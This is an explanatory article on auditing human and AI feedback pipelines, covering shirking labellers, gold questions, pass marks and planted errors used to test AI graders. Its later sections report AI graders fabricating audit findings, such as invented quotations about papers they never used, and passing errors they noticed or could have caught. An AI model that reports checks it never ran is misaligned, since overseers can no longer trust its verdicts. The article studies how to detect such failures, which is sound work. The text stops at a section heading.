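# Designing spot-check audits for human and AI feedback pipelines

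## What is a feedback pipeline, and what does shirking in it look like?

A feedback pipeline is the chain of people and AI models that produces and checks the judgements used to train and test an AI model. Most of these judgements are small. For example, a labeller (a person paid to judge or write examples) reads two chatbot answers and records which is better. An AI grader, a language model that scores outputs or checks labels in place of a person, can do the same job. A reviewer, either a person or a model, then checks some of the work. Any person or model in the chain can shirk, which means handing in a judgement without doing the work it should rest on. In a comparison of two answers, the recorded judgement is a single letter, A or B, so it looks the same whether the labeller read both answers carefully or clicked carelessly.

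In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that companies supplying human feedback for OpenAI's models had dismissed several contractors for shirking by having an AI model produce their feedback (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). One contractor said colleagues did this "all the time" and lost their jobs for it. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors in the story, replied that its contracts forbid using language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one.

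A second tier of contractors reviewed the first tier's work. An internal document barred these reviewers from using AI, even for grammar or translation, and from using GPTZero or any other AI detector, because such detectors are unreliable. It also barred them from revealing what had made them suspicious, since workers who know the signs can hide them. The signs included repetitive wording, frequent em dashes and very fast work. Reviewers and labellers also posted doubtful examples in chat channels and asked each other whether AI had written them. "Usually the answer is yes," one contractor said, but nobody in these exchanges knew the right answer.

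Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to either paying no attention and choosing between answers at random, or choosing the worst answer on purpose. All of this comes from four anonymous people and some leaked documents, which are good evidence that the practices exist but not of how common they are.

### How a judgement becomes a training signal

The work varies. In one OpenAI programme, which Cox described in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026), contractors read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of answers. Other projects involve more work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article on people who train AI to do their old jobs, follows professionals who write the prompts, the ideal answers and a long list of criteria for a good answer. Each task takes hours, and workers at a later stage review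 the result. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform every week.

The new model learns directly by imitating the ideal answers that labellers write. If a labeller pasted an answer from a chatbot, the new model learns to imitate that chatbot.

Comparisons take a longer route. Developers usually assume that every answer has a hidden score, r, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set out the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

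P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability is one half when the scores are equal, and it rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, whose scores make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The labellers' choices therefore affect the chatbot indirectly, through those scores.

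AI grades enter the pipeline at the same points. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models labelled pairs of answers using the same guideline as human annotators, with up to eight labelled examples attached. Grades can also be used to test models. *DarkBench* (2025), a test for manipulative behaviour in chatbots, uses three language models to judge free-text answers. A careless grade there isn't used for training, but it changes the reported result.

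How much does shirking weaken the signal? Liu and colleagues offer a simple model of it. With probability θ the labeller does the work and chooses A as often as a careful person would, a share p of the time. Otherwise the labeller tosses a coin. The share of labels that favour A is then

θp + (1 − θ)/2.

If careful people prefer answer A 90% of the time, but labellers skip the work and pick at random on 40% of occasions, the recorded share falls from 90% to 74%. The score gap that the reward model learns shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05, so A still scores higher, but by less than half the proper margin. If the same 40% of labels instead come from people who deliberately reverse the careful choice, the share falls to 58% and the gap to 0.32, because a reversed label lowers the share by exactly twice as much as a random one, on average.

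The contractor who chose badly on purpose doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating the same kind of material. For one person that is roughly right, because a single coin-tosser among a hundred labellers lowers the 90% only to 89.6%. Errors from coin tosses also average out across items. Errors from a chatbot may not, because workers who put the same question to the same model will tend to make the same mistakes, and adding more such workers does not dilute those mistakes.

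### Four causes of a bad label

A bad label is one that differs from the label a careful, qualified judge would give. Honest error, real disagreement, shirking and sabotage can all produce bad labels, and they need different remedies. For example, retraining helps someone who misunderstood the instructions, but not someone who never opened the file.

An honest error occurs when a labeller does the work but gets it wrong, perhaps by overlooking a false date in the fourth paragraph. These errors are more common on hard items. The labeller tends to spend more time on longer and harder material, writes comments that refer to things actually in it, if they write any, and does well on easy items.

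Real disagreement involves no mistake. Two careful people can prefer different answers because one values brevity and the other detail, and each will give much the same answer after a second careful look. Liu and colleagues point out that this variety makes it hard to tell whether a labeller is trying. In their formula, skipping the work lowers the share for the preferred answer by (1 − θ)(p − ½). On the 90% comparison above, that came to 16 percentage points. Where careful people split 55 to 45, the same amount of shirking lowers the share by only 2 points, so a lot of shirking can go unnoticed in a pipeline full of close calls.

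Shirking should lead to mistakes on easy items as well as hard ones, and to working times that don't depend on how much there is to read. When a labeller shirks by asking a chatbot, people look for other clues. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowd workers (people who take small paid tasks online). Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI use. Twenty-eight of the 44 cited an AI-like style, 28 cited unusually fast completion, and 14 cited answers that were too similar across workers.

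Speed is a doubtful sign of AI use. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded keystrokes, pasting and timing during a short survey about drones. The people they suspected of using AI took a median of 607 seconds, against 372 for everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no support to the idea that AI users finish faster. Repeated copying and pasting was a more useful sign, as was a wrong answer to a simple comprehension question, which 67% of the suspected AI users answered correctly, against 91% of the others. Any chatbot could have answered that question, but Xu and Malkin guess that these people used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice questions.

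A different keystroke study suggests the opposite about quality. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* examined 928 participants on Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit paid volunteers, and found that about 9% had typing that did not match their answers and that these people outperformed the honest participants by up to 1.5 standard deviations. So a labeller who delegates work to a chatbot may look careless or like the best worker on the project, depending on which parts of the job the chatbot did.

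Consistent sabotage produces accuracy far below chance on clear comparisons. Someone who picks at random is right about half the time, while someone who always picks the worse answer is almost never right. Scoring that low requires reading the material, so a consistent saboteur does the work and then reverses the result. The contractor in the 404 Media story mixed random choices with deliberately bad ones, so their accuracy would fall somewhere between the two. A saboteur who reverses one label in fifty would be very hard to tell from an honest worker making ordinary mistakes.

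### What counts as shirking for an AI grader

An AI grader shirks when it returns a verdict that does not rest on the evidence it was given. Shirking implies some blame when the word is applied to people, but the definition for an AI grader has to work without it. Suppose the grader receives a report and the spreadsheet it is based on, with instructions to check every figure. If it approves the report without using the spreadsheet, it has shirked, even if the figures are right.

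The definition does not depend on motive. The cause might be the grader's training, an input too long for it to handle well, or a software fault that dropped the attachment before the grader could read it. The effect is the same for the person who relies on the verdict.

Because the definition concerns behaviour, an auditor can test for shirking by changing the evidence so that the correct verdict changes, then checking whether the grader's verdict changes too. Experimenters do this by planting errors. One unchanged verdict proves little, since a grader can consult the spreadsheet and honestly misread a cell. Honest error is a much less plausible explanation when verdicts stay the same across many such changes. The grader's written explanation is weaker evidence, because a model can write "I checked the totals against the file" even without the file.

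### How much AI use have researchers measured?

The first well-known estimate of AI use by crowd workers dates from June 2023. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, one dollar each to condense medical abstracts into about 100 words. They trained a classifier on summaries that people wrote before ChatGPT existed and summaries that ChatGPT wrote, then applied it to 46 new ones. The classifier rated 46% of these as more likely than not to have been written with AI help, and 33% as at least 98% likely. Keystroke data gave some support to these estimates, since the classifier flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

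That study used a small sample and a task chosen because chatbots do it easily. A follow-up on Prolific in July 2023 put AI use at around 30%. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) then tested ways to prevent it with 720 workers, in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. Asking workers not to use AI and showing the text as an image, so that they could not copy it, cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. The AI-assisted summaries were more alike than the human ones but kept more of the essential keywords. The researchers also warn against treating AI use as cheating. Using a chatbot is shirking only when the buyer is paying for the worker's own judgement, as in the labelling contracts in the 404 Media story, which is not the case for plenty of other online work.

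The best recent measurement is far larger and gives a much lower rate. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) used the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users who also worked on Prolific, rather than guessing from style. It matched their conversations by time to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. Workers had used ChatGPT on 7,100 of these, or 1.00%, and the rate showed no upward trend. Although 68.4% of the workers had used it on at least one submission, 21 people, about 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of the cases.

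Two further findings bear directly on labelling. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector for open-ended text does not screen. And researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the assisted work, including all 60 decided cases in which the instructions had plainly forbidden AI. Whatever was keeping the rate down, it was not the fear of losing the fee. (How pay and checking together change effort is a question with its own mathematics.)

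The 1% estimate could miss some AI use because Sehgal and colleagues could see only ChatGPT, while three-quarters of the people who donated their histories used another AI service more than once a month. Choosing weekly ChatGPT users pushes the estimate up. An AI model also sorted the conversations, after a check against human judgements on 100 submissions, so the best measurement of AI use among crowd workers itself depends on an AI grader and a small human audit.

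The rate of apparent AI use also varies widely by platform. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms and found signs of AI use in 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. They had no independent way to know who had used AI, so both figures could reflect misses and false alarms, but such errors seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. Fully automated respondents, with no person involved, are a separate problem. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a rate of 16% on Mechanical Turk and describes the platform as the one troubling exception in the study it covers.

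None of these numbers measures the rate in commercial labelling. Prolific studies are mostly short, while professional labelling tasks can take hours, and Sehgal and colleagues found AI help more often on longer and better-paid work, so the commercial rate may well be above 1%. There is also evidence that some projects have had much worse problems. Futurism, citing documents obtained by the magazine Inc., reports that contributors to a Scale AI programme for training Google's systems flooded it with gibberish, wrong information and GPT-generated reasoning between March 2023 and April 2024, and that many still got paid.

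Ordinary inattention is also expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models read the word "they", had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowd workers. It still paid all 41, so the cost of 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33.

### A worked example: 100,000 labels and four stages

An invented pipeline, with the same dimensions wherever it returns, makes the remaining terms concrete.

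| Stage | Who does it | Labels covered | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 100 labellers, 1,000 comparisons each | 100,000 | 100% |
| First check | one AI grader | 100,000 | 100% |
| Second check | reviewers | 5,000 | 5% |
| Final check | an expert panel | 250 of those 5,000 | 0.25% |

Suppose for now that every comparison has a clearly better answer, that ten labellers toss a coin on all their items, and that the other ninety work carefully but get one item in thirty wrong. The coin-tossers produce 5,000 bad labels and the careful workers 3,000. The coin-tossers also produce 5,000 correct labels without doing any work, and checking only whether each label is correct won't flag those. Detecting shirking therefore usually requires a labeller's record over many items.

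The AI grader now checks every label. Its miss rate is the share of bad labels that it passes. If it passes 2,400 of the 8,000 bad labels, its miss rate is 30%. Its false-alarm rate is the share of good labels that it wrongly flags. If it flags 4,600 of the 92,000 good labels, its false-alarm rate is 5%. Because good labels vastly outnumber bad ones, even this 5% rate means that 45% of the 10,200 labels it flags are good.

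The same two rates describe checks on people. A rule that flags nine of the ten coin-tossers and nine of the ninety careful labellers has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, but half the people it flags did their jobs. If a flag leads to dismissal, as it did for some of the contractors in the 404 Media story, nine careful labellers lose their work. Detectors can also miss AI-written text. When Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West gave GPTZero ten summaries that ChatGPT had written, it caught six, a miss rate of 40% on a very small test of a 2023 version.

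In a real pipeline nobody would know that 8,000 labels were bad. Somebody has to find the bad labels by comparing finished work with trusted labels, which are judgements from the most reliable source available, here the expert panel. A spot check compares a randomly chosen piece of finished work with a trusted label, and the audit rate is the share of finished work that is checked this way. If both the reviewers' 5,000 and the panel's 250 are random draws, the audit rate is 0.25%. The panel should then see about 20 bad labels, of which the AI grader will have missed about six, and the owner can estimate the grader's miss rate only from those 20. The panel provides an average of two or three trusted labels per labeller, far too few to distinguish someone who tosses a coin from a careful worker.

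The experts' trusted answers can be wrong, because experts can also make mistakes or shirk. When careful people disagree on a comparison, the panel's answer is partly a convention, and a labeller who sides with the minority is marked wrong without having made a mistake.

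## How do gold questions catch careless labellers, and when do they fail?

The expert panel in the worked example judged 250 finished labels, two or three per labeller. With gold questions, the panel settles the answer to an item once, and the owner mixes that item, unmarked, into the work of all 100 labellers. Forty gold questions let the owner check each labeller against the experts forty times, using only forty expert judgements. The owner also pays for 4,000 answers that add nothing new to the dataset.

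The method comes from large crowd-work jobs. *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) describes how it worked at CrowdFlower, a company that ran such jobs. Workers judged whether products matched a shopper's search (an iPhone case, for instance, doesn't match a search for "iphone"). They had to get through 20 gold items before they earned anything. After that, five gold items came with every 20 ordinary ones. Workers saw an explanation immediately after a wrong answer, got a warning if their score was low, and were blocked if it stayed low. Of the 149 people who took the entry test, 116 passed.

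### Making and hiding the questions

The simplest way to make gold is to take ordinary items from the job, have several experts answer them separately, and keep the ones on which they agree. Because experts are expensive, Oleson and colleagues at CrowdFlower proposed in *Programmatic Gold* (2011) that software should produce most of it. A person looks through finished work for the mistakes that workers typically make, and a program then introduces those mistakes into items with known answers. If workers keep accepting listings for the wrong model of phone, say, the program can swap the model numbers in correct listings and turn out as many "wrong model" questions as the job needs. (Planted errors for AI graders rest on the same idea.)

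Liu and colleagues use a reward model to shortlist candidate gold questions from comparisons between chatbot answers. They pick the unlabelled comparisons where the model's predicted preference is furthest from 50:50, and suggest that experts then filter these. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model's prediction matched the recorded choice more than 90% of the time on the tenth of items where it was most confident.

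A gold question should look like ordinary work, appear at an unpredictable point and be shown to each labeller only once. The right answers also need to be balanced. In a comparison task, if A is the right answer to eight of the ten gold questions, a labeller who always clicks A gets eight right. Le and colleagues randomly assigned 255 workers to five versions of a job in which "not matching" was the right answer 83% of the time. The versions differed in how often it was the right answer to the gold questions, from 8% to 84%. Majority votes were most accurate, at 87.7%, when the gold was split almost evenly between matches and non-matches, compared with 85% when it had the same skew as the job. Individual workers did best with gold that matched the job's skew, but their 79% accuracy was still below the 83% they would have scored by clicking "not matching" every time.

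### Where should the pass mark go?

Suppose each labeller answers ten two-way gold questions, and these are a little harder than the comparisons in the first example, so a careful labeller gets 90% right. A guesser, who tosses a coin on everything, gets 50% right. A half-guesser, who works carefully on half the items and guesses on the rest, gets 70% right, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. If the answers are independent, a labeller with accuracy a gets exactly k of the ten right with probability

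C(10, k) · aᵏ · (1 − a)¹⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of ten. Adding up the terms from the pass mark to ten gives the chance of passing.

| Pass mark | Careful labellers who pass | Half-guessers who pass | Guessers who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 99% | 65% | 17% |
| 8 of 10 | 93% | 38% | 5% |
| 9 of 10 | 74% | 15% | 1% |
| 10 of 10 | 35% | 3% | 0.1% |

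Requiring a perfect score rejects 65% of careful workers. If the 100 labellers consist of 80 careful workers, ten half-guessers and ten guessers, a pass mark of ten would reject 52 of the careful workers and nearly all of the others. A pass mark of eight would reject about 21 people: nine or ten guessers, six half-guessers and six careful workers. The other four half-guessers would stay on the project.

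No pass mark on a ten-question test separates half-guessers well from careful labellers, but a longer test can. With 40 gold questions and a pass mark of 33, 96% of careful labellers pass, compared with 6% of half-guessers and almost no guessers. Even a long test measures only accuracy, so a labeller who scores 70% may be guessing half the time or working hard at something they find difficult.

How many gold questions are enough? Every one takes the place of an ordinary item. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (2013), worked out the best balance for numerical estimates, such as prices. Their simplest model gives each worker a personal bias, such as a habit of guessing low, plus some random noise. The gold questions reveal the bias, and the owner subtracts it before averaging the workers' estimates. If k of each worker's ℓ items are gold, and r workers answer each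 ordinary item, the average squared error is

(σ² / r) · (1 + 1/k),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. More gold shrinks the second factor, but it leaves fewer answers for ordinary items, so r falls in proportion to ℓ − k. The best k is roughly √ℓ, which comes to nine gold questions for a worker who answers 100 items and 31 for one who answers 1,000. If workers also differ in how noisy they are, the best number for 1,000 items rises to a little over 50.

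The formula fitted forecasts of American football results well. It gave slightly too few gold questions for students' guesses at the prices of household goods, but this made little difference to the error. It was not designed for two-way labels or for decisions about who keeps their job. It makes the combined estimates as accurate as possible, but an owner who is about to dismiss someone needs to be sure about that person. For preference data, the 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues recommends between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, which is at least similar in size to the formula's answer.

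### When should a gold question be retired?

Gold questions become less effective with reuse. Le and colleagues warned that returning workers can memorise them, and used only new ones in their experiment. Instant feedback makes memorising easier because it reveals which items were gold and their answers. Some designers accept this and show gold questions openly to train workers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports that this approach improved the accuracy of the boxes workers drew around objects in images by 7%. A pipeline owner who does this still needs hidden gold questions for testing.

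A gold question with the wrong official answer should be removed at once. On the ten-question test with a pass mark of eight, one such question raises the share of careful labellers who fail from 7% to 21%. If labellers with excellent records keep getting a question wrong, its official answer may be wrong.

### Attention checks and realistic gold

Many researchers use a cruder test, the instructed attention check, which tells the participant what to click. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study in which crowd workers labelled posts about well-being, put three of these checks into each bundle of 30 posts and excluded the work of anyone who failed two. This rule is lenient when there are few labels to choose from. Someone clicking at random would pass half the time with two labels and about 16% of the time with four.

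Liu and colleagues compared instructed checks with realistic gold in an experiment on Prolific. They asked 90 people to pick the safer answer in each of nine pairs of chatbot answers to dubious requests. Two of the nine pairs were gold, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the basic fee. For 45 participants, the gold questions looked like the others. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added sentence telling them which answer to select. They then measured accuracy on the remaining seven pairs.

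| Type of gold | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Realistic gold questions separated better labellers from worse ones by a wider margin, but the evidence is weak. On seven questions, a gap of 11 percentage points is less than one question per person. With only 45 people in each group, the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance. Someone answering by coin toss also has a one-in-four chance of getting two gold questions right, which makes both comparisons less clear. The people who failed the gold questions were still right more than 80% of the time, so discarding all their work would mostly discard good labels.

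A better reason to distrust instructed checks is that they measure whether participants notice an added sentence, not how carefully they compare the answers. In one of these questions, the task was to choose the safer answer, but the added sentence told participants to select an answer explaining how to humiliate a former partner online. A participant who compared both answers carefully but missed that sentence would fail, while one who read only that sentence would pass.

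Liu and colleagues derive two criteria for good gold questions from their model of bonus pay. The correct answer should be highly certain, because otherwise a labeller's "wrong" answer may only reflect a different taste. The question should also have the same format as normal work, because otherwise labellers can answer the gold questions carefully and everything else carelessly. Instructed checks have certain answers, but their format differs from that of normal work.

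The two criteria are hard to meet together because the most certain comparisons also tend to be the easiest. In the Prolific experiment, the reward model assigned a probability above 99.99% to the gold answers in the realistic comparisons. A labeller who skims can get questions like that right and still miss a false date in the fourth paragraph of an ordinary answer. Gold questions made from typical mistakes, as Oleson and colleagues proposed, can test for closer reading. Careful labellers will also fail these questions more often, so the owner should first try them on people known to be careful and set the pass mark by their results.

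Designers can also underestimate how hard a check is. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) describes an attention check that was meant to be simple and easy to spot. Only 24% of the crowd workers passed it, despite a bonus for passing. Either the rest were not paying attention, or the check was harder than its designers thought.

### Tasks with no right answer

Some comparisons can't serve as gold questions because careful labellers disagree on them. Liu and colleagues give the example of "What is the history of the bed?", with two long answers that cover much the same ground. Suppose careful labellers split 55 to 45 on each of ten comparisons like this, and the owner treats the majority's choice as correct. With a pass mark of eight, only 10% of careful labellers would pass, compared with 5% of guessers.

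Choosing clear comparisons as gold questions avoids this problem but leaves close calls untested. A labeller could judge carefully when one answer is obviously better and pick at random when the two look similar, and the gold questions would not catch it. Each random pick on a close call does little damage, as the earlier arithmetic showed, but the owner still pays for it as if it were a real judgement.

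Gold questions are even harder to use when the judges are a chatbot's own users, who sometimes see two answers to their question and click the one they prefer. Because the company doesn't choose the questions, it can't include one with a known answer. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) suggests taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. The earlier formula for a labeller who sometimes tosses a coin then applies to each user. If careful users pick the stronger model's answer 70% of the time, a user who always tosses a coin picks it 50% of the time, and one who sometimes does falls in between. The company can estimate the careful users' rate by having experts judge a few tens of examples, then estimate each user's attention from their past choices. Without that rate, it can't tell whether a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time is careless.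 That user could be fully attentive if careful users also pick it 60% of the time, or mostly guessing if careful users always pick it. The method can also mistake unusual taste for carelessness, since a user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style will look inattentive.

### Labellers who recognise the gold

Gold questions stop working once labellers can pick them out. In the example pipeline, each ordinary comparison goes to one labeller, while a shared gold question goes to all 100. Labellers who pooled what they had seen would notice that some items had gone to all of them.

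Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, showed that software could exploit this pattern. They simulated this on the records of a real job with 76,183 judgements from 230 workers, in which 4.3% of the questions were gold. Once the software had gathered enough data, workers needed to answer only about half the questions to stay above the 70% accuracy that kept them on the job. The simulation assumed that every worker used the software, and the time saved would be negligible if only 10% did.

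In an experiment with 244 real workers, Checco and colleagues gave some of them a tool that correctly flagged every gold question. These workers spent longer on the flagged questions but, surprisingly, did not neglect the rest. Their overall accuracy was 87.3%, against 79.4% without the tool. Checco and colleagues suggest that knowing where the tests were may have relieved some of the stress of hidden monitoring. However, the workers knew that the tool came from the people who had set the task, which probably discouraged cheating. When the tool missed a third of the gold questions and was unsure about another third, workers behaved much as they did without it.

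The defences are expensive or weak. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of one job. Giving out the least-used gold questions first made no significant difference. Keeping the same workers for longer helps, because fewer newcomers need an entry test and each gold question is shown less often. Software that generates a new gold question every time would be better, provided the questions don't share a recognisable pattern. Spot checks avoid the problem because the owner chooses each item after the labeller has finished it, but each check needs a fresh expert judgement.

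### Labellers who ask a chatbot

If a labeller pastes every comparison into a chatbot, the chatbot answers the gold questions too, without the labeller having to recognise them. The gold score then measures the chatbot's accuracy. In *Real-World Summarization*, two language models, Gemma 3 and o3-mini, passed an attention check that 76% of the crowd workers failed. Choosing gold questions with a reward model probably makes this worse, since a comparison that is easy for one model is likely to be easy for others.

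One response is to make copying harder or to watch for it. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* banned AI use, blocked known browser agents (AI tools that operate web pages by themselves) and flagged participants who copied the text of a post. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for 51 people on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% might still have used AI, compared with the 83.7% they had suspected without the block. But 29.4% of the responses were now useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

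Xu and Malkin also found that questions with no single right answer can help reveal AI use. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of the suspected AI users wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while 69% of the others wrote "round" or "circle". The difference is useful for comparing groups, but it is far too weak to show that any one person who wrote "sphere" used AI.

None of this helps much when the labeller only chooses A or B. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose that the owner give the same items to a chatbot and then measure how much workers agree with one another beyond what the chatbot's answers explain. Two workers who did the task themselves should agree on some items that the chatbot got wrong, while two who copied it will agree often, but only because of its answers. An owner could apply the same reasoning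 to gold questions by keeping those that experts get right and popular chatbots get wrong. Such questions will become harder to find as chatbots improve, and they may be hard for careful people too.

### What happens to people who fail?

Careful labellers face a higher risk than the pass-mark arithmetic suggests, because most projects test people more than once. A careful labeller who answers ten new gold questions every week, with a pass mark of eight, has a 7% chance of failing each time. Over twelve weeks, 58% of careful labellers would fail at least once, so a rule that dismisses people after a single failure would remove most of them.

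Employers and researchers act on weak evidence. Of the 44 researchers in a survey who had noticed AI use, 17 rejected submissions and 17 blocked workers, mostly on the basis of signs that Velutharambath and colleagues, who ran the survey, consider unreliable. Rejections can also exclude workers from later tasks. Xu and Malkin recruited only people with approval rates above 98%, so three rejections in a hundred tasks would have disqualified someone. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) estimates that workers put in about two and a quarter months of full-time, badly paid work to qualify for better-paid tasks.

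Workers often can't tell how their employers are judging them. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report based on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews, lists unclear evaluation metrics among their complaints. In the survey, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Among those whose employers set an estimated time for each task, more than half felt that it was often too short to do the work accurately. The union is campaigning on these issues, but the complaints matter for reading gold scores because a badly trained or rushed labeller can score 70% without ever guessing, and secrecy about how work is judged makes that score hard to contest.

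If the owner acts only against labellers who also fail a second ten-question test, the share of careful workers falsely accused drops from 7% to 0.5%. The two tests together still catch 89% of guessers, but only 38% of half-guessers, down from 62%. The owner can also show accused labellers the questions they got wrong, so that they can point out a faulty gold answer or a confusing instruction. The owner then has to replace those questions, because they are no longer secret.

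## Do AI graders skip the work, and do planted errors reveal it?

A planted error is a mistake that an auditor puts into the material on purpose. It tests an AI grader much as a gold question tests a labeller. In the example pipeline, the expert panel's spot checks found only about 20 bad labels on which to test the AI grader. The pipeline's owner could create 200 more by reversing labels known to be right.

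AI graders have missed a large share of the planted errors in most published experiments. In some cases the grader may have checked the work and still missed the error, and a few of the experiments help distinguish this from skipping the check.

### How many planted errors do graders find?

In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a misspelling, a reversed claim (such as "deteriorations" for "improvements") and an absurd phrase (such as "dolphin choir" for "supply chain"). They asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers.

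| Papers | Planted errors | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 2, one at a time | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| 10, in batches of seven and three | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| 48, in six batches of eight | 144 | 4 (3%) |

In the last round, the model never reported any difficulty. It returned tables of findings, with page numbers and quotations, about things like a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster" that appeared in none of the papers. Whatever the cause, this was shirking, because the model couldn't have based those findings on the papers.

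The cause is unclear. Parekh and colleagues describe the result as a collapse at large batch sizes, but the large batches held only eight papers, and the model had found 15 of 21 errors in a batch of seven. The researchers also supplied every paper as a web address, so the results would look much the same if Gemini failed to fetch some papers and carried on without them. The researchers tested only the free version of one model and ran each round once. The experiment shows that an AI grader can invent a whole audit, but not how often this happens.

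Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and compared eleven AI systems, including two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. All eleven systems together found 93, and the seven they missed were omissions. For one of these, Litvak deleted a paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions, and no system asked about them.

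These scores don't measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the comments that weren't about planted errors were right. Systems that commented more also tended to find more of the planted errors. An AI model matched the comments to the planted errors, and Litvak checked only some of its results.

The errors in *ENGTRACE* by Gull, Safder and colleagues (2026 revision) were much smaller. The researchers took 120 correct solutions to engineering problems and changed one step in each. They altered a digit in half of the solutions, and in the other half they misstated a rule but left the numbers alone, for instance by inverting a formula above a calculation that still used it correctly. Each AI grader saw the altered step and, separately, the original, along with a correct worked solution. An error counted as caught only if the grader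 flagged the altered step and not the original.

| Grader | Altered digits caught | Misstated rules caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 of 60 | 8 of 60 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 43 of 60 | 16 of 51 |
| Grok 4.6 | 52 of 60 | 22 of 60 |

None of the graders flagged an unaltered step, so these catches are genuine. The misses are harder to interpret, because they could come from a grader that checked the arithmetic and ignored the formula, or from one that read the formula and misjudged it. Graders could also label a step "other", and counting that label as a catch raises the number of misstated rules caught to as many as 33 of 60.

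### Did the graders use the evidence?

One way to tell whether a grader skipped the work or couldn't do it is to find errors it can catch, then change something else and see whether it still catches them. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, did this with answers that cited out-of-date documents, using 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. The graders saw a question, an answer, and the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and the new standard. In some runs, the graders also saw a line from a register showing whether the cited standard was still in force.

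When the register was correct, the graders caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then removed half the replacements from the register, so it wrongly listed 24 old standards as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each grader caught.

| Grader | Texts only | Texts and faulty register | Same, with a warning that the register is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
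| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The graders had caught many of these errors from the texts alone, so they could do the work. When the register line was added, they still had the same texts but usually passed the answer without comment. This experiment comes closest of the planted-error experiments here to showing that graders skip the work.

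Most of the lost catches did not return even when the register line read only "no replacement recorded", which was true. This weakens the more charitable reading that the graders trusted a register listing a standard as in force, as a careful person might. The reply format explains some of the failures to report errors. When Shah and colleagues let graders report a conflict between the register and the texts, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 errors, but the other three graders rarely or never did. With only 24 errors from one collection of documents, the differences between graders are uncertain. Showing an AI grader that an earlier reviewer approved a label might have a similar effect, but the experiment did not test that.

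In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) found a different failure, in which graders noticed an error but passed the work anyway. The test used AI agents that looked up results and ordered drugs in simulated patient records. Ghafouri made 416 copies of correct runs, each with one error, and gave them to six graders. The graders had the most trouble with errors in which the agent misreported a value from the record, flagging only about half of them even with the full record. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from graders that had passed a faulty run, and in nine of them the grader acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record. Those graders had checked the evidence, but either thought the error harmless or failed to act on it.

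### How to build a planted error that measures checking

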